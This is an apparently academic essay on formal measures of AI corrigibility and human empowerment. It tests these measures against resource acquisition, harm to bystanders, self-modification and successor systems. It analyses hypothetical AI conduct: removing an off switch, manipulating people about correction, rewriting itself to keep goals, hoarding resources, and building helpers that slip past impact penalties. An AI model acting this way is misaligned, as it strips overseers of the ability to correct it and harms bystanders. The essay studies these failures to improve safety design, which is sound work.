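A formula fails the first test if it scores an AI higher for doing what the principal asked and also gathering resources for her than for doing what she asked and stopping. The second test is whether the score drops when someone else was using those resources and loses them.

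### Why resources raise the score

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would by default have an incentive to acquire resources, and Soares helped develop formal models that support his argument. Omohundro's argument treats resources as a means to some other goal, but a formula for general power rewards the AI for acquiring the resources themselves, because the principal's score rises as soon as she could use them, even if she never does.

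Each doubling of the number of goals the principal can attain adds 1 bit to her power, so going from a thousand goals to a million raises it from about 10 bits to about 20. As she gets richer, each additional goal adds less power, but it still adds some.

They may not even slow down, because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour, in which case power in bits is plausibly proportional to money. Suppose $100 pays someone to settle one two-way question as the principal wishes. With $1,000 she can settle ten questions, which gives her 2¹⁰ possible combinations of answers, or 10 bits. With $1 million she has 10,000 bits.

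The AI stops acquiring resources only when the drawbacks or the delay outweigh the gain. In Heitzig and Potham's metric, with ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, postponing all the principal's goals by one step lowers her power by 0.029 bits. Doubling the number of goals she can attain adds 1 bit, which outweighs a delay of up to 34 steps. Suppose the AI can double that number every ten steps by investing money, but she can't use the money until the AI stops investing. Each further ten steps then adds 1 bit and subtracts 0.29, so the AI keeps investing until growth slows to less than a third of that rate.

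Their long-term objective does discourage reckless acquisition, though the AI still takes any gain that is safe. With its parameters for inequality and risk set to 1, the objective averages 2^(−b) over the possible futures, where b is the principal's power in bits, and converts the average back into bits. Suppose a venture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving her with 0 bits and otherwise gives her unlimited power. The average is 0.001, which converts to 9.97 bits, so the AI turns the venture down if she already has 10 bits.

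The AI also has to hand the resources over in a usable form. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that a remote control for the universe doesn't empower you much if you don't know what the buttons do. As with the tea and coffee buttons, Heitzig and Potham's metric gives the AI a reason to label them, but no reason to avoid taking control of the universe in the first place.

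### Harms's formula and its repairs

The reader who suggested halving the subtracted term in Harms's formula conceded that this doesn't stop the AI from accumulating resources and giving them to the user. The garden and playground example shows why. The principal's orders are clear, and the plot she asks for is worth 1 to her. In the third column below, the AI also gives her money, which is worth 0.2 to her whether she wants a garden or a playground. In the fourth, it buys the neighbouring plot and turns it into whatever she ordered for the first, doubling the value of the result.

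| Version of the formula | Obeys | Obeys and gives her money | Obeys and buys a second plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Subtracted term halved | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Subtracted term dropped | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Third set of values added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The money is worth the same whichever values she acts on, so its value appears in both terms of the original formula and cancels. If the subtracted term is halved, only half of that value cancels. The second plot raises the score under all four versions because it makes her order count for more, so the reader's objection applies to the original formula too. Harms limits the gain by requiring all values to lie within a fixed range, but the AI still has a reason to keep buying until it reaches the limit.

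Harms calls it incorrigible for an AI to accumulate power while an order is unclear. He bases this on what he wants corrigibility to mean. He and Potham intend the AI to acquire resources only as its principal directs and on her behalf. None of the four versions contains that condition. They measure how much her choice affects the result, but not whether she chose to have that much influence.

In a comment on his essays, Harms discusses an AI that is shopping for its principal and has spare computing power. He thinks a corrigible AI should use this computing power to look for opportunities to empower her. He wonders whether an AI that follows the rival rule of doing what she means might instead think about general ways to accumulate resources. But if "empower" refers to her general power, his own AI would also look for ways to make her rich. His distinction holds only if the corrigible AI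 is looking for ways to make itself easier to correct.

### When helping one person costs another

None of these scores accounts for the neighbour who used to live on the second plot. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to such a person, using gridworlds with three agents: an assistant, a user it is supposed to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square. They aren't competing, since both can stand on the square at once and neither's reward affects the other's.

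The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go. It learns by trial and error to increase one of four measures of the user's options: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the number of squares the user can reach, and two measures of how widely the user's final positions vary. Yang and colleagues tested each measure in four example grids.

| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
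|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes | The assistant pushed a box into a hallway and left it there, which trapped the bystander |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | The bystander lost about as much power, although the user gained less |
| Move any box without being present in the grid | The bystander lost power |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | The bystander lost power, and the assistant used the freeze more and more during training |

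The bystander lost power under every measure in every grid. In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. It could also have pulled the box back after pushing it, but it received no penalty for the bystander's loss.

Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and the keys that unlock them to make 110 versions of the first grid. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

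These figures don't measure how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a real home. Yang and colleagues designed the grids by hand around a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time, they started the user in a trapped position, and all 110 versions have the same walls. The simulated people follow planned paths to their goals. But the experiments show that the assistant can harm a bystander even if the two people aren't in conflict. It is enough that they share something scarce, that the assistant can control it, and that the assistant's objective includes only one of them.

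The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, an assistant with this objective increased the bystander's power 52% of the time and had no significant effect the rest of the time. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly compared with the assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues had expected the sum to work less well for the bystander. They doubt that it is a good objective for an assistant meant to help one particular person, but add that an assistant that maximizes it may be better aligned with society's interests.

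### An aggregate that protects the weakest

A sum of bits doesn't depend on who has them. Two people with 3 bits each have 6 in total, and so do two people with 5 and 1. Heitzig and Potham's objective also includes everyone, but it gives more weight to those with less power. If person h has I_h bits, their aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h),

where a higher ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality. The table uses ξ = 1.

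| Power of the two people (bits) | Sum | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 5 and 3 | 8 | 2.68 |
| 10 and 2.1 | 12.1 | 2.09 |

Moving 2 bits of power from a bystander to the AI's user lowers the aggregate from 2 to 0.91, so the AI has a reason not to do it. If the user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses nothing, the aggregate rises to 2.68, so the AI is still rewarded for making people more powerful than they asked to be. The reward for each further bit shrinks quickly. Even if the user's power became unlimited, the aggregate would only reach 3, because one of the axioms gives no weight to someone who is all-powerful.

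The last row shows that the AI may still take from one person to help another. The user gains 7 bits and the bystander loses 0.9, or almost half of the goals that were within reach, but the aggregate still goes up. If two people start with equal power and ξ is 1, a large enough gain for one can offset any loss of less than 1 bit to the other.

Protection also weakens as more people gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k others who also have 1 bit each can make up for taking away one person's last bit, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this covers only one other person's gain. If two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2, the AI can leave her with no choice at all. To protect her against gains by 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. The aggregate would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power, and the AI would have little reason to help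 anyone else.

Heitzig and Potham concede that even their present degree of inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They also expect difficulties over who counts as a person. These are serious because, under their formula, adding anyone with finite power lowers the aggregate. One person with 3 bits gives an aggregate of 3, and two such people give 2. The AI can't exploit this in their framework because the set of people is fixed. If the AI's actions affected who was born or whom it recognized as human, it would gain by keeping the number of people down.

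### The AI's own power

The aggregate includes only human power, so the AI's own power can grow without affecting it. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and tells a person what it discovers. If only the AI can understand some of the findings, its abilities grow faster than the person's. They call this inadvertent power-seeking and say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people also become more powerful.

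Resource acquisition is a problem for corrigibility because the principal then has to correct a system whose abilities are outgrowing her own. If the AI's model of her is wrong, its mistakes also become larger as it gains resources. She can't detect this from the aggregate, since the AI calculates it from the same model.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the AI assumes that it may become corrupted and start reducing human power. It then has to weigh the harm it could do, if corrupted, with any capability it acquires. Suppose that controlling the electricity grid would let the AI raise a person's power from 3 bits to 6, but that a corrupted AI in control of the grid would leave her with 0. With the parameters set to 1 again, the AI leaves the grid alone only if it puts the chance of corruption above one in nine. At any lower probability it takes over the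 grid, so the AI's caution depends on the probability the designer chooses.

### What each remedy gives up

Measuring only the principal's power to correct the AI removes most of the reward for making her rich, but the AI then needs a separate goal to be useful. This measure also gives the AI no reason to avoid harming outsiders. Robert Wilbin, summarizing an interview with Harms, notes that the AI Harms wants to build would have no harmlessness goals or moral values. It would therefore protect a bystander only if its principal wanted it to.

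A cap gives the AI no credit for raising the principal's power beyond some level. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* makes a similar case for bounded goals. An AI whose reward rises with every paperclip it makes has an incentive to destroy civilization for the raw materials, and a bounded goal is meant to remove that incentive. But below the cap, the AI still gains by acquiring resources, including other people's, and if it is unsure whether it has reached the cap, it gains by acquiring a little more to be certain. The level is also hard to choose, because the paint catalogue with 1,024 shades would use up a cap of 10 bits by itself. If the designer sets the cap at the power the principal would have without the AI, the AI gets no credit for acquiring resources or for ordinary help.

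A penalty on the AI's own power would discourage the growth that Heitzig and Potham's aggregate leaves out. Attainable utility preservation already includes such a penalty. The essay on Kulveit's ideas proposes a penalty for every bit that flips in the system, small at first and then rising steeply, so the AI has to weigh the benefit of more reasoning against the penalty. Either approach makes the AI less capable at legitimate work such as research. Neither addresses the reader's objection to Harms's formula, because an AI that gives the money away may end up with little more power than it started with.

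Counting everyone's power is the only one of these remedies that protects bystanders directly. It requires the AI to model what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many. The principal also loses any special standing. Suppose she has 3 bits of power without the AI, and its only benefit to her is the off switch, which adds 1. Nine other people have 3 bits each while the AI is running and 2 if it isn't. The AI expects her to switch it off for good. With ξ = 1, the aggregate is −1.25 if she does and −0.32 if the AI removes the switch and keeps running, so the AI removes the switch, which it would have no reason to do if it counted only her power.

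## Testing self-modification and successor systems

The remaining test is self-modification. A formula fails this test if the AI can keep a high score while its later self, or something it has built, escapes the principal's control.

### An objective that changes every day

Under Harms's present-weighted formula, the AI serves the principal as she is now, so its objective changes over time. On Monday it can foresee that on Tuesday it will care about Tuesday's principal instead. A reader of his essays objected that this gives the AI a reason to rewrite itself on Monday so that it keeps serving Monday's principal. This is the ordinary incentive to protect a goal, except that the designers built the change into the objective.

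Harms replied that a corrigible agent wouldn't behave this way. It would warn the principal that tomorrow's version might not serve today's wishes, and ask whether she wanted to fix that. This is the behaviour he wants, but the formula might not produce it. He also argued from the formula that if the AI cares only about Monday's principal, then everything that happens later, including what the AI becomes, is part of the outcome she has values about. The AI should rewrite itself only if her order conveys that she wants it to, and what an order conveys depends on which values in the goal distribution Q would have led someone to give it.

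Suppose a principal orders a garden on Monday, and there is a 20% chance of a new order on Tuesday, equally likely to be for a garden or a playground. Some people who order a garden want one whatever they say later. For them, an AI that stops listening to new orders is worth 1 and an AI that keeps listening is worth 0.9. Others want whatever they asked for last, so for them the two values are reversed. If the AI maximizes the average value to everyone who might have given Monday's order, it stops listening when more than half of them are in the first group.

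Harms's original formula gives a worse result because of its subtracted term. People who would have ordered a playground also like being able to change their minds, so the benefit of listening appears in both terms and cancels, just as the benefit of a gift of money did. If inflexible people are equally common in both groups, the AI stops listening, no matter how rare they are. The principal can prevent this by ordering "a garden, but listen to me tomorrow", which an inflexible person wouldn't say.

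Harms conceded that there is a problem if nearly everyone in Q who would say "make paperclips" values nothing else. His weighting toward simpler values makes that likely. If "a garden" takes 4 bits to describe and "a garden, unless I later ask for something else" takes 10, the inflexible version gets 64 times the weight. The AI would then be 98% sure that a plain order for a garden came from someone who would never want to change it, although most real principals would.

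### Whether a fixed utility function can express corrigibility

A designer might hope to avoid this by giving the AI a single, fixed objective that always makes it accept correction. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021) that no such objective exists under one formalization of corrigibility. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function.

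In Turner's example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, for ten steps, and its reward depends only on its final state. At the first step, people are about to correct it. If it lets them, it must follow the policy they choose, such as going to A. If it disables the correction, it can move freely. Turner calls the agent *weakly corrigible* to a policy if at least one of its best plans lets the correction happen, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. Ideally, it would be strictly corrigible to every policy people might choose.

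If the reward depends only on where the agent goes, accepting the correction is never strictly better than disabling it, because an agent that disables it can still go where people would have sent it. Such an agent is weakly corrigible to "go to A" only if A was already one of its favourite places. To be weakly corrigible to all three policies, it must value all three places equally, which leaves it with no goal to pursue.

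The reward can also depend on whether people corrected the agent. If every corrected state is worth 1 and every state reached by disabling the correction is worth 0, the agent accepts every correction. But if people aren't planning to correct the agent and it can manipulate them into doing so, it will, because corrected states are still worth more.

One commenter pointed out that the agent should also have the option to leave people alone and remain uncorrected, with the means of correction intact. The table shows what happens if that option is available and disabling the correction is worth 0.

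| Value of ending corrected | Value of ending uncorrected, with correction still possible | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Manipulate people into correcting it |
| 0.9 | 1 | Talk people out of correcting it |
| 1 | 1 | Neither, but it also has no reason to avoid manipulation |

The commenter proposed the last row, using a compensating reward from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). That paper constructs agents that satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata, but it describes a case where such an agent is less corrigible than we would like. Turner replied that manipulation would still be among the agent's best plans, so the agent wouldn't be strictly corrigible. Even the slightest benefit from manipulation would make the agent prefer it.

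Different histories can lead to the same final state, so a reward based only on final states can't distinguish them. Suppose people are going to correct the agent at the second step anyway. If the agent manipulates them into that decision at the first step and erases their memory of this, the final state is the same as it would have been without the manipulation.

A designer can escape the argument by dropping one of its assumptions and letting the utility function cover the whole history, including the agent's own actions. One version from the comments rewards final states but withholds the reward if the agent disables the correction. Turner considered this hacky because it simply rules out the bad action, and manipulating people still earns as much reward as leaving them alone. The designer would also have to list and prohibit everything that counts as manipulation.

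The reward could also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Attainable utility preservation does this by comparing the AI's action with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to a correction towards A or C, the AI is worse off avoiding it. Turner doesn't consider the method a solution because it produces this behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

Measures of the principal's power drop the same assumption more completely. As another commenter noted, "humans have control over the AI" is a claim about what would happen if the humans chose differently, so it depends on the AI's policy as well as the outcome. Turner's argument therefore doesn't rule out formulas like Harms's or Heitzig and Potham's, but it does rule out replacing them with a fixed reward for states in which the principal appears to be in charge.

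Another approach is to give the agent incomplete preferences. If an agent has no preference between being corrected and being left alone, adding a small bonus to either option may not create one. The agent would then have no reason to give up anything it values to influence the decision, though it might still manipulate people when doing so required no sacrifice.

Turner also assumed that the agent can't affect which correction people choose. If it can, it has less reason to avoid correction altogether, but more reason to steer people towards a correction that suits its original goal.

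In a note added in 2023, Turner called the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real systems don't follow optimal policies and rewards mostly serve to update a network during training. That is a good reason not to use the result to predict how a trained model will behave, but anyone who writes a formula for an AI to maximize makes the same assumptions Turner did.

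### Penalties that miss a successor

An AI can also keep its own objective and build another system to do what that objective discourages. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how this undermines attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to collect gold. The AI could score 10 on this goal by itself, or 1,000 with a powerful helper, so building the helper would normally incur a penalty of 990. But the AI can program the helper to interfere whenever the AI tries to collect gold, so that it could still score only 10 and the penalty would be 0. Since the AI never actually tries to collect gold, the helper never interferes and can use all its abilities on the AI's real task.

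The penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, so the AI can evade it by restricting its own future actions, even without a helper. In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, the penalty discourages a robot from approaching a button because the robot would then be better able to press it. A robot that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the button without a penalty.

How much freedom the helper gains depends on the baseline. If the formula compares each action with doing nothing for a single step, the AI can build the helper and then do nothing forever, and its penalty stays at 0 whatever the helper does. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the helper can walk past the button, but the AI may incur a penalty if the helper presses it. In Armstrong's terms, a limit on the power to do something has become a limit on doing it.

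The trick hides gains in the AI's abilities but not losses. A penalty for becoming too weak still works, because a helper outside the AI's control doesn't restore what the AI itself has lost. Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in both directions, so the AI would need a helper it controls only partly. Armstrong demonstrates this in small worlds and expects a clever AI to manage it elsewhere, though each auxiliary goal adds a constraint.

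The obvious repair is to count the helper's abilities as the AI's own, but that requires defining a helper. Armstrong points out that the AI could use a boulder rolling in the right direction. It makes no sense to ask what the AI could attain if the boulder chose another route. Turner instead used the AI's own goal as the auxiliary goal, so that a helper that limited the AI's measured ability would also limit its success. Armstrong answered that the AI could program the helper so that, at each step of construction, continuing to build and pausing had the same expected value. Once the helper was running, the AI could again do nothing and incur no penalty.

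### Whether measuring the principal's power avoids this

Turner's policy-modification corrigibility, as noted earlier, overlooks any helper agent that the AI builds. Measures of general power handle this case better because they cover what the principal could attain in a world that contains the helper. If the helper takes over her land, her score falls, whether the helper is classed as an agent, a boulder or part of the original AI. However, the AI's model has to predict what the helper will do, which may be difficult if the helper is more capable than the AI that built it.

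However, a version of Armstrong's trick still works. His helper behaves well in the hypothetical cases that determine the penalty and acts freely in the real one. A successor could help the principal with every goal she might have had except her actual one. If she could attain any of 1,000 equally weighted goals for certain, losing one would reduce her power by log₂(1,000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. An AI that also had its own task would accept that loss for almost any gain on the task. Giving her actual goal more weight would help, but learned weights have the problems described earlier, including giving the AI less reason to keep the off switch.

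Even without this trick, a high score for general power doesn't mean that the successor accepts correction.

### Requiring successors to be corrigible

A designer can instead make accepting correction an explicit requirement for successors. Nayebi defines a corrigible AI as one whose subagents all shut down on request, leave the shutdown switch alone, and build only subagents that meet the same conditions. To satisfy this definition, he has every new subagent receive an exact copy of the original AI's values.

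He then proves a bound on the chance that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible action, even if it has learned its values imperfectly. But the theorem applies only to very short-sighted AIs. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights on the AI's separate goals, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible reward. One of the margins is always less than M/4, so γ has to be below 1/9, which means the AI gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. The bound also grows quickly with time. If γ is 0.1, each additional step makes it about ten times larger, so the learning errors must be tiny for the bound to be useful after even a few steps.

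Copying values also doesn't help if someone later changes the copy. Nayebi shows that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his definition. The proof uses the halting problem: no program can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and violates the definition only if the program stops. A perfect checker of agents could therefore be used to determine which programs stop.

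A designer can still prove that one particular successor is safe, especially if she designed it to be easy to check. She can also check any agent over a limited number of steps, and Nayebi gives conditions under which this can be done efficiently. But a successor that misbehaves only after those steps would pass. An AI that can choose its successor's design has to choose one that people can verify, and a score for the principal's power gives it no particular reason to do that.

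### Losing the ability to learn

In the failures described so far, the AI gains something by escaping correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes how an AI could become incorrigible without a motive to resist. It calls an AI *teachable* if, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still absorb new human information, such as corrections or revised goals, and use it in its decisions. *Corrective leverage* is the extent to which a limited correction produces a change that carries over to new cases. An AI is *structurally incorrigible* if it can no longer learn from correction, whatever its intentions.

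They describe three ways this could happen:

- The AI may discard concepts that don't help with its task. If it can no longer represent consent, for example, it can learn a correction about consent only as an isolated exception.
- It may change how it learns, so that corrections have less effect than rewards from its task. If each of twenty changes reduced the weight on corrections by 10%, only 12% of the original weight would remain.
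- The part of the AI that approves changes may come to reject any that would make it easier to correct.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an AI could have an incentive to make such changes, since corrections may reduce the reward it expects. This argument is closer to the older worry that an AI would resist correction. The new claim is that an AI could lose its teachability as a side effect of getting better at its task.

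The theory comes from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025). They study a learner that can change the set of rules it chooses from. They measure the size of this set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. They prove that the learner is guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever their distribution, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

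Suppose an AI sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten points. If the principal corrects ten of its answers, the AI can therefore comply with all ten corrections and still classify other points in almost any way.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee teachability. It compares what the AI learns with the best rule still available to it, and even that rule may be bad. An AI that has reduced itself to a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of 0, so it easily meets the theorem's condition, yet no correction can change what it does. The theorem therefore addresses an AI whose set of rules grows too large, but not one whose set becomes too small because it has lost a concept such as consent.

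The 2026 paper adds a separate requirement for this, a *learnability floor*, under which the AI must reject any change that reduces its corrective leverage below a set level. The floor extends a rule from the 2025 paper, which allows a change only if it reduces errors on held-out examples by a fixed margin and keeps the set of reachable rules within a cap. Neither rule works if the AI can edit it. The researchers suggest enforcing the rule from outside or also applying it to changes in the rule itself, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting whatever enforces it.

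In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on artificial data, either to a fixed budget or to more than twice that budget. Both versions then received the same limited correction.

| Result | Stopped at the budget | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Improvement from the correction, on held-out data | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

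The correction helped the second version about 12% less, although the two were almost equally accurate beforehand. Wang and colleagues predict this pattern, but the difference is only 0.0006, and the reported variation in each figure is more than five times as large. The classifier also only trained for longer and didn't modify itself. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration. Other research they cite is better evidence that the problem is real. It found that deep networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience.

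The 2025 theorem also assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. A principal's corrections don't fit this assumption, because she makes them when she notices something wrong, and what she notices depends on what the AI has done. She may also change her mind about what she wants.

Some measures of correction power would fall if an AI became less teachable. Suppose the principal can retrain the AI to follow any of seven policies, including its present one, or switch it off. These eight options give a policy-modification corrigibility of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the AI stops responding to retraining, she can only leave it as it is or switch it off, so the score falls to 1 bit. The AI would still satisfy Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, because it shuts down when she asks.

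Teachability alone isn't enough for corrigibility either, because its definition doesn't specify who may teach the AI. An AI that learned equally well from its principal and from a stranger who wanted to misuse it would be highly teachable, but the stranger could undo the principal's corrections as easily as the principal made them.

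## Maximized quantity, constraint or disposition

None of the formulas passes all four tests, but how much a flaw matters depends on how the designer uses the formula. An AI that maximizes a formula's score will search out the formula's errors, while one that only has to keep the score from falling may never come across them. A designer can have the AI maximize the score, use the score to limit how the AI pursues some other goal, or alter an ordinary goal so that it includes accepting correction. She can also leave formulas out of the AI's objective and train it on examples of corrigible behavior.

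### Maximizing the measure

The best argument for making the measure an AI's only goal is that no other goal then competes with it. Harms warns that if an AI balances corrigibility against other goals, those goals may erode its corrigibility, because most goals are easier to reach when nobody can interfere. An AI that cared only about the principal's power to correct it would have no reason to give up the off switch for the investment plan described earlier.

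The objection to maximizing a formula is that a maximizer finds whatever the formula gets wrong. Harms's formula looked reasonable until he worked out that the highest-scoring policy would ruin the world. Even if an AI isn't malicious, when it compares millions of plans, the one with the highest score will often be one that the formula overrates.

Heitzig and Potham therefore propose soft maximization, in which the AI chooses higher-scoring actions more often without always choosing the highest. The probability of an action a is proportional to

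2^(β × Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the AI expects after the action, and β is the strength of maximization. At strength 0, the AI chooses at random. As β increases, it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest score.

| Advantage of the better action | Odds at strength 1 | Odds at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1.07 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
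| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | About a billion to 1 |

Only differences between scores affect the odds. Postponing all the consequences lowers every score by the same number of bits, so the AI is as reluctant to disempower people in the distant future as it is to disempower them today.

The designer has to compromise when choosing β. If it is too low, the AI often takes actions that the metric correctly identifies as harmful. Setting it too high makes the AI reliably take actions that only seem to empower people, because its model is wrong or the metric misses some aspect of power. Heitzig and Potham consider it almost certain that their metric misses something.

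Softness helps only with small errors. If the formula overrates an action by 20 bits, the AI favours it by about a million to one even at strength 1. Lowering the strength to 0.1 reduces those odds to 4 to 1, but the AI then chooses an action that really is 3 bits better than its alternative only 55% of the time.

Softness is also risky when mistakes are permanent. Suppose keeping the off switch scores 1 bit more than removing it. At strength 10, the AI removes the switch about once in a thousand decisions, so if it faces the choice 1,000 times, it has a 62% chance of removing the switch at least once. Adding alternatives also makes the AI less likely to choose the best action. If one action is 1 bit better than each of 1,000 others, the AI picks it 51% of the time at strength 10 and 0.2% of the time at strength 1. A designer who described the same bad action in a thousand slightly different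 ways would make the AI more likely to take it.

Soft maximization also doesn't change which action scores higher. If disabling the destroy button scores 1 bit more than leaving it alone, the odds are still 1,024 to 1 at strength 10 that the AI disables it.

### Limiting how far the measure may fall

A constraint removes the reward for pushing the measure ever higher. Heitzig and Potham mention two constraints that a designer could add to another goal: human power must never decrease, or it must never fall below its initial level. They point out that an AI may be unable to satisfy such a constraint.

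Suppose a storm will reduce the principal's power from 5 bits to 4, and the AI can keep it no higher than 4.5. Every available action, including doing nothing, then breaks the rule, and the rule doesn't rank the violations by severity. The rule can also forbid ordinary help, such as building the house the principal has chosen, because building it reduces her power from 3 bits to 0.

A designer could instead require the AI to leave the principal with at least as much power as she would have if it did nothing. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule. But the rule would allow the AI to do nothing about the storm, since she would have had 4 bits anyway, and it would still forbid building the house.

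### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi ranks several safety requirements above the task and gives each its own utility. His game adds messages and hidden information to the off-switch game. The AI can carry out a plan immediately, propose it and wait for the human's approval, or shut itself down.

| Priority | Utility | How the AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
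| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, as in attainable utility preservation |
| 5 | Task | Any value from −B to B |

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five. If the weights are α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order, they must satisfy

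- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

where c is the smallest caution penalty, other than zero, that the AI can incur.

For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. An AI that acts without approval loses 2 × 34 = 68. It could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from caution and 2 from the task, or 67 in total, so it waits for approval. If c were 0.01, the weight on caution would have to be more than 200 times the weight on the task, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

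Nayebi proves that for a single step, an AI following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch as it was, says nothing false and minimizes side effects. Among such policies, the AI picks the most useful. The result holds regardless of how much the AI and the human each know or how often the human makes mistakes, so the robot that was 99% sure of its plan and bypassed an unreliable human would instead wait.

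This is an advantage over deference that depends on uncertainty, but the theorem proves less than it may seem to, because the first utility directly rewards the AI for waiting. The game's rules also ensure that an AI that waits will shut down if told to, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that asks for permission and then ignores the answer.

In a February 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi explains why such an AI wouldn't accumulate options. The switch utility compares the AI's action with doing nothing and can't exceed 0, so the AI gains nothing by making the switch more accessible than it already was. But the same comparison penalizes improvements. If the switch is broken, repairing it changes the probability that it works from 0 to 1 and lowers the switch utility by 1, even if the human approved the repair. Soares and colleagues' requirements include repairing broken safety measures.

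The workshop version also says that the caution utility blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. That leaves the AI free to mislead people about choices they could later reverse.

### Corrigibility without benefit

Nayebi's proof that corrigibility and benefit are independent uses two examples. In the first, the AI's plan is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A perfectly corrigible AI describes its plan truthfully, waits for approval, and then carries out the plan worth −2. In the second, the plan is worth slightly more than 0 and shutdown is worth 0. An AI that disables the switch and acts at once benefits the human without letting her decide.

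The first example depends on an inattentive human and a harmful shutdown. If Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions hold, Nayebi's ideal AI has an expected value of at least 0 for the human in the one-step game.

### How much error the ranking tolerates

A real AI would have to learn the five utilities from data. Nayebi bounds the probability that such an AI acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or causes an avoidable side effect. In one step, it is at most

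(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the AI's estimate of its total score, and ε_ctrl is how far its policy falls short of the best one. The Δs are safety margins, the amounts by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1. If both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 5.5%.

But ε_model is the error in the weighted total, and the weights magnify the errors in the individual utilities. If the AI misjudges each of the five utilities by up to 0.001, the total can be wrong by 0.101, which puts the bound on the failure rate far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Other weights give a tighter bound, but as long as c is 0.1, it is always more than 160 times the error in each utility. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, the AI would have to estimate every utility to within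 about 0.00006.

It would also need this accuracy in every possible situation, because the theorem uses the largest error. The paper's abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which can be tiny even if the AI is badly wrong in a few rare cases.

The guarantee for many steps is weaker still. It applies only to very short-sighted AIs, as noted earlier, unless the designer clips the rewards, and clipping the total could also shrink the safety margins. Two other parts of the theorem promise very little:

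- The bound on net benefit is useful only if the task utility is at least B in every safe situation. Since B is the maximum, it would have to be exactly B every time, and the formula then allows no error at all. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't show that the AI would do harm.
- Nayebi represents the loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the AI never commits any of the listed failures, the probability that the meter passes 0.9 within ten steps is at most 96%.

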